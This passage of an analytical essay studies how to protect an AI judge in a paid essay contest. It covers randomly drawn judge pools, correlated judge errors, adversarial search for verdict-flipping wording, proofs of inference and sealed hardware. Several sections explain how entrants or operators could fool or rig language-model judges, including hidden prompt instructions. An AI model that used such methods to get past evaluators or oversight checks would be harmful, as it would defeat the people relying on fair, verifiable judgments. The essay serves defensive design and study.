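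Obscurity still has some value. Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that hiding a defense works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each and don't share what they learn. A hidden pit in a path will catch the first intruder, but not the tenth if the others talk. By this reasoning, secrecy should protect a judge used for a single contest, with three entries per person, better than one that screens job applications every day for years.

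### Anderson's argument for openness

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that in an idealized case, publishing a system helps attackers and defenders equally. Many people who favor open software argue that publishing a system makes it safer because more people can find and fix its faults, but attackers can find those faults too.

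His argument uses a standard model of how testing removes bugs from large programs. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of finding another bug in the next hour is about K/t, where K is a constant. Now suppose that closing the system makes everyone λ times slower at finding bugs. The defenders' t hours then do only as much good as t/λ hours would have done on an open system, which leaves more bugs behind. But the attackers are also λ times slower at finding what is left:

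$$\frac{K}{t/\lambda} \times \frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

The attackers' chance of success per hour is the same as before. Anderson added that real systems differ from this ideal in many ways, and that the choice between open and closed should depend on those differences.

Secrecy's effects on attackers and defenders cancel out only under certain assumptions. An AI judge violates several of them, and most of these violations help the attacker when the judge is open. One assumption is that secrecy slows both sides equally. But an operator always has its own copy of the judge and can search at full speed for changes that flip a verdict, so secrecy slows only outsiders. If few of those outsiders are volunteers looking for faults and many are entrants trying to win $50,000, the operator loses little help by keeping the judge closed.

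Defenders must also be able to fix what they find. A pinned judge can't change once entries open, so a flip that a volunteer reports on the second day stays usable until the contest ends. Even before entries open, the operator can't fix a flip by correcting a line of code and has to reword the prompt or retrain the model, which may leave similar flips in place and create new ones.

The number of faults matters too. Suppose a judge has a million flips, all equally hard to find, and the operator finds and removes 10,000 of them. A cheat who finds one of the million has a 99% chance of finding one the operator missed. Anderson had made the same point about large programs a year earlier, in *Why Information Security is Hard*. It applies even more strongly to language, because an entrant can phrase an argument in a practically unlimited number of ways.

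Honest users of ordinary software also report faults because crashes annoy them. An entrant whose weak essay wins by accident has no reason to report it, so the operator would have to pay people for finding flips before pinning the judge. A public trial with rewards would bring a judge closer to Anderson's conditions, but publishing the final version on the day entries open would not.

His argument also concerns only outside attackers. Keeping the judge secret does nothing to stop a dishonest operator, and makes one harder to catch.

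### What secrecy costs honest people

The Houston teachers had to accept scores that they couldn't check. A secret judge would put a rejected entrant in the same position.

Secrecy can also make an honest judge less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this using the example of a bank deciding on loans. Applicants can spend money or effort to look better on paper without becoming better borrowers. A bank that expects this sets a higher standard for approval to compensate.

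Suppose the bank wants to lend to people with a score of at least 60, and that applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to ten points but no more. The bank sets the cutoff at 70. If applicants know this, someone with a score of 62 raises it by eight points and gets the loan, while someone at 59 would need eleven points and doesn't try. The bank makes the right decision in every case, even though applicants who started between 60 and 70 gamed the system.

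If the bar is secret, applicants have to guess. Someone at 62 who thinks the bar is 66 stops there and gets rejected. Someone else at 62 who thinks it is 75 gives up at once. The applicant at 59 still has no worthwhile way to reach 70. All the new mistakes therefore fall on people who deserved a loan. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in errors the price of opacity:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

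Here f is the bank's real rule and f̂ is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. Ghalme and colleagues proved that the first is higher than the second under certain conditions, in which case the bank does better by publishing its rule. In their model, applicants learn from other people's results, so in practice secrecy would probably do the most harm to applicants with few well-informed acquaintances.

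This model assumes that gaming costs more the further an applicant is from the bar, so the bank can allow for gaming by raising the bar. But an entrant with a copy of the judge can search offline, and changing the verdict may cost a few dollars however bad the essay is. In that case, no higher bar would separate the good essays from the bad. The model therefore supports telling entrants clearly what the judge rewards, but it is less useful for deciding whether to give them the weights too.

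### The Dutch fraud-detection case

A Dutch court had to weigh the risk of gaming against the need for checks in a case about SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud in benefits and taxes. SyRI combined personal data from several public agencies and flagged people whose records suggested a higher risk. The government used it mainly in poorer neighborhoods. It refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people who knew them could change their behavior to avoid detection.

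In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had said that the system simply compared data and used no self-learning methods, but the court couldn't verify this because it had no access to the model. The state didn't automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, so they couldn't contest the result. The court also noted that the system might discriminate, and nobody outside the government could rule this out.

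The government's fear of gaming would be more justified for an AI judge that reads essays. Someone who wants to look less suspicious to SyRI has to change their records at several agencies, whereas someone who enters an essay only has to reword it. But the AI judge would still need checks. The court objected that no outsider could test SyRI, but it didn't insist that the state publish the model. It left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could make up for the lack of public insight, and it criticized the law for not requiring an independent review before each use of the system.

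## Choosing the judge at random after entries close

An operator can publish every file and still keep entrants from rehearsing the official run, by letting chance pick the judge once entries have closed. The random number is the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs recommended, and even the operator doesn't know it while people are still writing. In the $50,000 contest, this would work as follows:

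1. Before entries open, the operator draws up a numbered list of judges, called the pool. Each item is a complete combination of weights, prompt, decoding settings and seed. The operator publishes a commitment to the list, and usually the files as well. The rules name a source of public randomness, the time at which it will produce the number, and the formula that turns the number into a position on the list.
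2. Entries close, and the operator publishes a fingerprint of the full set, so that nobody can add or edit one later.
3. At the announced time, the source publishes its number. It could be a national lottery or a beacon, a service that issues signed random numbers at regular intervals.
4. The formula picks the judge. With 20 judges, it could take the remainder after dividing the number by 20.
5. The operator runs that judge on the entries, then publishes the verdicts, the random number and any of the judge's files that are not yet public. Anyone can repeat the division and replay the verdicts.

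After the event, outsiders can check as much as they could with a single pinned judge. Before it, an entrant can run their entry on all 20 judges and learn that, say, six would accept it. They then know their chance is 30%, but they must now pay the $100 fee without knowing whether they will win.

### A precedent from hash tables

Programmers have used the same idea against a similar attack. Many programs store data in a hash table, which sorts items into numbered buckets so that the program can find an item without searching all of them. A formula called a hash function calculates the bucket number from the item's text. Items normally spread evenly across the buckets. If they all land in one bucket, the program has to read through every item already there each time it adds another, and it becomes very slow.

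Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that outsiders could cause this on purpose. The hash functions were public and always gave the same output for the same input, so an attacker could work out colliding inputs in advance. In half an hour on an ordinary processor, they found 46 short strings that could be combined into about 97,000 colliding inputs for the Perl programming language. One version of Perl took almost two hours to load inputs made for its own hash function, but two seconds to load inputs made for another version's. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches networks for intruders. After they sent it chosen data for six minutes at less than dial-up speed, Bro was missing up to 71% of the traffic it was meant to inspect.

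They recommended universal hashing as the remedy. The program picks its hash function at random from a large family, and that choice acts as a key. An attacker who knows the whole family still can't prepare collisions without the key. In the contest, the pool corresponds to the family and the random number to the key. A program has to hide its key for as long as it accepts data, but the operator can publish the number immediately because nobody can change an entry anymore.

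Universal hashing is safe partly because its functions are designed so that any two different inputs collide under only a tiny share of them. AI judges lack a comparable guarantee, because nobody knows how to build a set of judges in which any given wording fools only a tiny share.

If the pool is small, an entrant can also target a large share of it. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a hash table could have only a few possible sizes, an attacker can prepare a separate stream of data for each. Likewise, an entrant with three entries and a pool of ten judges can tailor each entry to a different judge. If the operator draws one judge for the whole contest, there is a 30% chance of drawing one of those three.

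### The odds after a draw

Let f be the share of the pool that wrongly accepts a particular undeserving entry. A single draw accepts the entry with probability f. If the operator draws three judges and follows the majority, the entry wins when all three accept it or exactly two do:

$$f^3 + 3f^2(1-f) = f^2(3-2f)$$

If all three have to accept, the chance is f³.

| Share of the pool fooled (f) | One judge | Majority of three | All three |
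|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

(These figures assume a large pool. With ten judges, three of them fooled, and no judge drawn twice, the majority figure would be 18.3% instead of 21.6%.)

A majority vote of three judges helps the operator only when the cheat's entry fools less than half of the pool. If it fools more than half, a majority vote makes the cheat more likely to win. Requiring all three judges to accept always lowers the cheat's chance, but it also hurts honest entrants. If 95% of the pool would accept a good entry, a single judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, a majority of three rejects it 0.7% of the time, and a rule requiring all three to accept rejects it 14.3% of the time.

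The operator could also run the entire pool of judges and follow the majority. An entry that fools 40% of the pool would then always lose, and one that fools 60% would always win. This is better than drawing one judge at random if nobody can fool more than half the pool. If somebody can, they can again be certain of winning, which the random draw was supposed to prevent.

None of these rules makes a large fixed prize safe by itself. At f = 30%, a single draw gives a $100 entry an expected return of $15,000. Cheating stops being profitable only when the chance of winning falls below 0.2%. If every judge drawn has to accept, that takes six judges at f = 30% and 59 at f = 90%. The good entry above would get past six judges 74% of the time and past 59 only 5% of the time. Even if everyone knows how to fool just one judge in a pool of ten, f is at least 10%, and a single draw gives a $100 entry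 an expected return of at least $5,000.

### Searching against the whole pool

With a published pool, an entrant can try to raise f directly by running each version of the entry on every judge and keeping the version with the lowest average gap between "No" and "Yes". With ten judges, each trial takes ten times as much compute, so a search that took half an hour on one judge would take about five hours. The search is also harder because the same wording has to work on several judges at once.

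Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image recognition, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a model misclassifies it. Earlier work had reported that choosing between two models at random made such attacks much less effective. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack used in those tests was too weak. It chose changes using the average of the two models' errors, which could produce a picture that fooled neither. Their attack works on the models one at a time and keeps a change only if the average accuracy doesn't rise.

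One pair of models classified 61.1% of pictures correctly under the old attack but only 40.7% under the new one. A single model with ordinary defensive training classified 45.7% correctly, so the random draw had reduced accuracy under attack. The best policy for that pair was to use the stronger model every time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three models trained to have different weaknesses. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the pictures altered to fool one of the others. But when the system picked one of the three at random, the new attack cut its accuracy from 43.4% to 14.9%. So even if an operator finds that inputs made to fool one judge rarely fool another, inputs that fool several judges may still be easy to find.

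Random draws can still help under some conditions. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives those conditions and a way to find the best probability of drawing each model. An attacker can adjust a picture much more finely than a sentence, so these percentages may not apply to text.

*Turning Bias into Bugs* tested a language-model judge that used one of three paraphrases of its prompt, picked at random, each time it scored an answer. This cut the attack's average gain by a little over 40%, but the attack still worked. The attacker saw only scores. An entrant with the published pool of prompts could run all three on every version of an answer and would probably do better.

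### Judges that make the same mistakes

Searching the pool is easier if its judges share weaknesses to begin with. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same cases. They combined five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt to get ten judges, which compared pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

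$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The result describes how much information the ten verdicts contain, not the chance that a crafted entry wins, but it is a good reason not to assess a pool by its size.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got an even lower figure of about 2.2 independent judges for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that level of correlation, a panel of similar judges, however large, would be worth no more than about 2.6 independent ones.

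These correlations change which values of f are common, but not the formulas for a draw, because f already describes one particular entry. Suppose that undeserving entries fool 30% of the pool on average. If each of them fools exactly 30%, a majority vote over three draws accepts 21.6% of them. If 30% of them fool every judge and the rest fool none, any number of draws accepts 30%, even if the vote must be unanimous.

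Several obvious ways of varying the pool of judges achieve little. Hossain and colleagues found that, on their main dataset, the errors of judges with different styles of prompt were as closely correlated as those of judges with the same style. Two copies of a model that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models made many of the same mistakes as decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

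Choosing more accurate models doesn't solve the problem either. Three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time in Hossain and colleagues' test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Mixing strong and weak judges did help. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges also lowered the average judge's accuracy from 89% to 78%. That loss matters more when the operator draws a single judge than when all the judges vote, because a single draw is only as accurate as the average judge.

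The leading models in that test are also closed, so they can't be part of a replayable pool. Open-weight models can share many of the same errors too. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, two open models settled 1,189 market questions using the same evidence. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama-3.3-70B was also wrong 77% of the time.

All of these studies counted mistakes on ordinary inputs. Judges' mistakes may overlap less on crafted inputs, since text tuned to one judge's weights tends to work poorly on others. Choosing the judge at random should therefore protect most against entrants who rely on such text, and least against those who use a trick that works on almost every judge.

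### Why new seeds add little

The easiest way to lengthen the list is to include the same judge many times with different seeds. Seeds have no effect at a temperature of zero, so the operator would have to add a random string to the prompt. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tried this on nine commercial models and 14 judging tasks. Depending on the task, between 0% and 15% of verdicts changed, but between 0% and 9% changed when the researchers repeated the request without a string. They had also chosen cases on which judges were likely to be unsure.

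Raising the temperature makes the seed matter more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested two old models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the rate of changed verdicts from 2.8% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.9% to 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The changes occur mostly in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. Its verdict never changed on 40 of the pairs, and on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of them.

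A cheat can avoid close cases by searching longer. If they find wording with a gap of F = −4 on a judge that answers in one word, the judge answers "Yes" about 98% of the time at a temperature of 1, so a pool of a million seeds for that judge has an f of about 98%. Drawing only the seed therefore barely affects the cheat, but it may decide the result for honest entrants whose work is near the line, because they haven't run such a search.

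### Random tests in benchmark design

*Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes random draws mathematically. The paper is about benchmarks, where a developer trains a model to do well on an evaluator's tasks, so its results apply to a contest only by analogy, with judges in place of tasks.

The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters, but the evaluator knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably prevent this. For any rule that distinguishes between models at all, there are possible tasks outside the set that would make the developer's best choice a poor one for society.

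Now suppose that the evaluator keeps the set private and, once the model is finished, scores it on one task drawn at random. The developer does best by maximizing the average score over all the tasks that might come up, weighted by how likely each one seems. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then limited:

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \text{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

Here μ is how much each task matters, and π̃ is how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss is zero if the developer expects tasks in proportion to how much they matter.

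By analogy, a random draw gives an entrant a reason to please the average judge they expect instead of one particular judge. This helps if pleasing the average judge takes merit, but if every judge in the pool overrates the same kind of padding, the entrant will add padding. The benchmark result also depends on the developer not knowing the set, whereas if the pool of judges is published, an entrant knows which ones might come up. A developer who trains for more tasks gets a more capable model, but an entrant who rewords an essay to suit more judges may not improve it.

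The protection wears off when the evaluator reuses the set. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds, and there are N tasks in all. In a version of the model where the developer's expectations start out correct, the limit on the loss grows as the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask:

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \cdot \frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 400 tasks and ten drawn per round, the limit reaches a fifth of its maximum after ten rounds and half after 40. Drawing fewer tasks per round leaks less information but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover by continually adjusting the set to cover what it had neglected.

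If a contest's operator kept the pool hidden behind a commitment, the pool would leak in a similar way, because the operator must publish each judge after its draw to allow replay. With 20 judges and one draw per round, the eleventh draw has a 40% chance of picking a judge that is already public. The operator could replace each judge after use, though the new one may share the old one's weaknesses. Hiding the pool also stops honest outsiders from testing it beforehand. Truong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback, that private benchmarks can be harder to audit.

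A companion paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, reviews economic theories of deliberate uncertainty. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer announces that pay will depend on one of two sets of criteria, picked at random, so workers spread their effort over both. This can work better than any fully transparent scheme if workers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the employer does. Entrants in the contest probably don't mind the risk much, since each stands to lose $100 and could win $50,000.

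### Identical entries, different verdicts

If the operator draws a judge separately for each entry, two people could submit the same text and get opposite verdicts. Drawing one judge for the whole round prevents this, but it concentrates the operator's risk. Suppose 500 people use the same trick, which fools 30% of the pool. With separate draws, about 150 of them win and the operator owes $7.5 million. With a single draw, there is a 70% chance that none of them wins and a 30% chance that they all win and the operator owes $25 million.

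Another option is to calculate each draw from the random number and the entry's text, so identical entries always get the same judge. But then an entrant could change a comma and resubmit the entry to get another draw.

Even with one judge per round, a rejected entrant can run the other 19 judges and may find that 15 of them would have accepted their work. In the market study, at least one of the three models disagreed with the others on 13% of sports questions and 24% of political ones, which gives some idea of how often the draw would matter.

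Fixing one judge in advance doesn't remove this kind of luck, because close cases still depend on which judge the operator picks. But it lets honest entrants find out which kinds of entry that judge favors before they pay the fee, while a draw lets them find out only their odds.

The operator could ask people to decide when the judges disagree. In the market study, unanimous, highly confident verdicts were right 97.87% of the time, but they covered only 47% of the questions, so people would have had to settle the rest. An entry that fooled every judge assigned to it would never reach those people, because the judges would agree.

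### Keeping the operator from steering the draw

Dbouk and Shanbhag's analysis assumes that the model is chosen independently of the input and that no adversary can tamper with the choice. A dishonest operator could break that assumption in several ways, such as secretly redrawing the model to help a friend. If the friend's entry fools 30% of the pool, one redraw raises its chance of success to 51%, and having ten draws to choose from raises it to 97%. Replaying the judgment wouldn't reveal the discarded draws, because the chosen model would give the same result every time.

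The rules therefore have to identify a single number in advance, down to the minute the source publishes it. They also have to cover what happens if the source fails, because otherwise the operator could claim a failure whenever the result was inconvenient.

The source of the random number may be open to influence. Some blockchain applications use the fingerprint of a future block, but whoever assembles that block may be able to discard it and make another, which could be worthwhile with $50,000 at stake. Alternatively, several people can each commit to a secret number and reveal it after entries close, with the sum serving as the random number. One honest participant is enough to make the sum unpredictable beforehand. However, the last person to reveal can work out the result first and withhold their number if they dislike it, so the rules need a penalty for withholding and a fallback that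 doesn't amount to a second draw.

An operator can also cheat before the draw by filling the pool with judges that favor a friend. If 15 of the 20 judges are the same model with different seeds, a fair draw picks that model 75% of the time. Entrants can spot this if the operator publishes the judges' files before entries open. If the pool is hidden, they would find out only afterwards, and only if the operator reveals the whole pool rather than just the judge drawn.

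## Checking a verdict without publishing the judge

In all the designs so far, outsiders check a verdict by rerunning the judge, so they eventually need its files. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that people can check some things about a decision rule while it stays secret. They had in mind cases where publication would help cheats, such as the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit. They also pointed out that someone who has read a published rule can still suspect that an official singled them out on a whim.

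Their answer combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its hidden inputs. In the $50,000 contest, it would work like this:

1. Before entries open, the operator publishes a commitment to the judge's weights and prompt but keeps the files secret.
2. After entries close, the operator runs the judge and announces the verdicts.
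3. With each verdict, the operator publishes a proof that it holds files matching the commitment, and that running them on this entry gives this verdict.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. They all refer to the same commitment, so the operator must have used the same judge for everyone.

Kroll and colleagues use the US visa lottery as their worked example. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to secret court orders for surveillance. Under its proposal, judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent with one another.

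Such a proof establishes the answers to only two of the four audit questions: which judge ran and whether it ran correctly. If the hidden prompt contained an instruction to accept any entry that mentions a heron, every proof would still be valid. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objected more broadly to Kroll and colleagues, arguing that bias often comes from social processes outside the code, so technical guarantees about the code can't rule out discriminatory results.

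### Proving a model's run

A full log of the computation would be a poor proof, because it would reveal the weights and take as long to check as a rerun. Proof systems rely on random checks instead. Suppose the operator claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Multiplying them again takes about n³ multiplications. But a checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

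$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This check takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 5,000, that is 75 million, compared with 125 billion for recomputing the product. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about two billion, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion.

Real systems extend this shortcut so that the checker needs only a few random combinations of the hidden numbers. The operator commits to those numbers before the test, so it can't adjust them to pass. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the operator also mixes in random values so that the combinations reveal nothing about the hidden numbers.

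Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve has proved runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 megabytes each, and one H100 chip can prove about 111 tokens per second. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve.

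Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the same text. A chatbot company would struggle to do that for every message, but a contest could manage it. At 111 tokens per second, one chip could prove the verdicts on 500 entries of 1,000 tokens each in about 75 minutes.

FlashProve is best suited to a judge that answers in one word, because by default each proof covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. Solberg reports tests with texts of 1,024 tokens, which limits the prompt and entry together to about 750 words. If the judge writes out its reasons, an optional mode can check every token, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

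Sable can prove a whole reply, with up to 16,384 tokens of text in all. On one graphics chip, it proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents, so 500 entries would cost $32. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor and doesn't require the weights, so Sable could help an entrant who can't afford the hardware for a replay, but it wouldn't hinder offline search.

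Both systems prove runs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary runs too variable to prove exactly. In Solberg's tests, the most likely next token in the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions, and the whole-number version scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a standard knowledge test. These differences are a problem for a company that wants to prove the outputs of a model it already serves. A contest operator can make the whole-number version the official judge and measure its accuracy before entries open. That version also gives the same result on every chip.

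Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid the substitution by leaving the ordinary model running and proving a random sample of its steps, with some tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, it guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, or half of the generated tokens break the rules. That would catch a provider who secretly runs a cheaper model. That guarantee is too weak for a judge that writes 300 words of reasons and then a verdict, because a dishonest operator would need to change only the last word. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output.

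### Sealed hardware

An operator can certify a hidden judge with much less computation by running it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the chip maker's public key, then compare the fingerprint with that of the program the operator promised to run. The chip encrypts the memory, so even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read it.

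*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to let an auditor test a model when neither side wants to show the other its files. The developer sends encrypted weights to the sealed machine, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. The machine runs the test and posts the score to a public log, with an attestation that ties the score to fingerprints of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

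Their prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on an unsealed graphics chip. Graphics chips can now run sealed programs too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Sealing slowed the model by 33% to 38% while the auditors' tools were recording its internal values. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual slowdown without such tools at 5% to 7%, though their company, Tinfoil, sells this kind of hosting. Even if their figures are somewhat optimistic, sealing adds far less time than a proof that takes 70 times as long as the original run.

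The drawback is that everyone has to trust the chip maker and the people who set up the machine. In April 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published what it had found in a system that WhatsApp built to summarize private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. Several would have let an attacker defeat the protection while the attestation still looked valid:

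- The machine loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint. A dishonest employee could have used them to make it run extra code.
- The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware. Whoever controlled the host could have invented a device with access to the protected memory.
- The system believed the chip's firmware about which security updates it had, so compromised firmware could have lied.
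- Attestations contained nothing tied to the current connection. Someone who broke into one machine once could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four more. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta had built the system, not from the idea of sealed hardware, but it expects other systems to have the same faults.

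Like Meta, a contest operator runs the machine and is the party outsiders have most reason to distrust. The first fault would have let an operator add code that changed a friend's verdict while every attestation still matched. Physical access increases the risk. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia document that excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the company's sealed H100 chips protect against. An operator should therefore rent the machine from a company with no interest in the result, and publish the program so that outsiders can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. Trail of Bits found that Meta still had trouble publishing its program in a form that outsiders could rebuild and match.

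Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. A forger would then have to break every maker's hardware to fool everyone, but someone could steal the judge by breaking any one maker's.

### An open model in a sealed box

Sealed hardware can also hide the data while leaving the judge public. An open-source prototype from 2026 does this for audits between parties who distrust each other, such as an AI company and one of its customers. The two sides write and sign a plan listing every step, including the exact prompts and code. They send their encrypted data to a sealed machine running an open-weight model. The machine carries out the plan and releases only the results they agreed on. The plan can limit these to a yes or no, so at most one bit leaves the machine per run, whatever happens inside it.

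In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and the company may ask only what share of her conversations are about work. The machine first checks that the company's question stays within the agreed limits. It then sorts the conversations, removes anything that could identify a person or a very small group, and releases the totals.

The model's weights are public, so both sides can inspect it. Either side can also search offline on an identical copy, which the designers call a major difficulty.

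The first of two proposed remedies lists several interchangeable models in the plan and uses trusted randomness to pick one when the plan runs. This is the random draw described earlier, and it has the same weakness if the models share blind spots.

In the second approach, each side puts its own filter in front of the model, and the other side can't inspect it. The filter checks the input for attempts at manipulation. It can't change anything and can send out only a tiny amount of information, so neither side can use a filter to steal data. Each side has to trust only its own filter. Someone with a copy of the model still can't practice attacks on the other side's filter, and the designers expect the consequences of getting caught to deter most people from trying manipulation.

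In a contest, a filter would need a penalty behind it. Suppose the operator's filter catches 90% of crafted entries and the judge accepts the rest. A $100 entry would still have an expected return of $5,000. Cheating would lose money on average if the operator also charged about $5,500 for each attempt it caught:

$$0.1 \times 50{,}000 - 100 - 0.9 \times 5{,}500 = -50$$

A penalty that size would be unfair to honest entrants whom the filter flags by mistake. A secret filter also brings back the problem replay was supposed to solve, because a dishonest operator could block any entry and blame the filter. To address this, the operator could publish a commitment to the filter before entries open and the filter itself after the last verdict. A filter is smaller than a judge and easier to replace, so keeping it secret is closer to what Kerckhoffs recommended.

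### Appeals and the public ledger

The prototype's designers argue that if a flag is wrong, some evidence must exist that would clear the accused party, so that party gets a limited time to provide it. The party can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelled name, and have the machine rerun the check. Or it can propose a second question that would expose the mistake, for instance by establishing that an apparent reference to a public figure is the name of an internal product. The machine evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, so neither side can use an appeal to extract more data. Because false alarms can be corrected, the two sides can use a more sensitive check.

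A dishonest party could misuse appeals by submitting one small change after another until the flag disappears. The machine therefore adds every rejected question and every appeal to a public ledger that nobody can edit. If an appeal succeeds, the model adds a brief summary. An honest party should have an occasional correction on record, while someone trying to get around the check leaves a long series of failures.

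But the ledger records only what happens in the box. A cheat with the same open model can make all the failed attempts at home and submit only the version that works, which leaves a cleaner record than many honest people's. The ledger is useful mainly when the plan also has private filters or a random choice of model, because then a cheat can't finish the search at home.

The argument behind the appeals is also stronger for disputes about facts than for disputes about quality. An invoice or a product list can clear up a misread name, but an entrant whose essay the judge rated as weak has no such document. Letting that entrant make a minimal correction and run the judge again would only give them a fourth try in a contest that allows three.

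One reader of the proposal suggested using closed models instead, since it is much harder to search for inputs that fool them. The reader thought this could work if one side, such as a regulator, trusted the model, but warned that a model the other side didn't trust could leak information through its verdicts. For example, it could raise a false alarm whenever it detected a particular training technique in a company's data. That leak might be acceptable, since only a few bits would get out. If it isn't, five auditing firms from five countries could each supply a model, and the box would release only what a majority agreed on. Three of the five would then have to collude to leak anything.

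This protects well against a corrupt supplier but less well against a cheat, because models from different companies share many mistakes. The reader also worried that parties could tamper with the data they submit, and wanted the box to query a company's data center directly. A contest can't bypass the entrant in this way, because the entry is whatever the entrant chooses to write.

The prototype can run its example plans on real sealed hardware, but it isn't ready for serious use. Anyone can sign in as both sides of the demonstration and read the data. No real adversary has tried to defeat it, so nobody knows how well the filters or the appeals would withstand an attack.

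### Auditors with a private copy

The operator could instead give the secret judge to a few accredited auditors. A rejected entrant would ask one of them to replay the verdict. If the auditor's result differed from the operator's, a procedure like Verde could find the step where the two runs first differed. Auditors can also read the prompt, scan for backdoors and run altered cases, which a proof can't do. They can search for flips before entries open, while the operator still has time to fix them.

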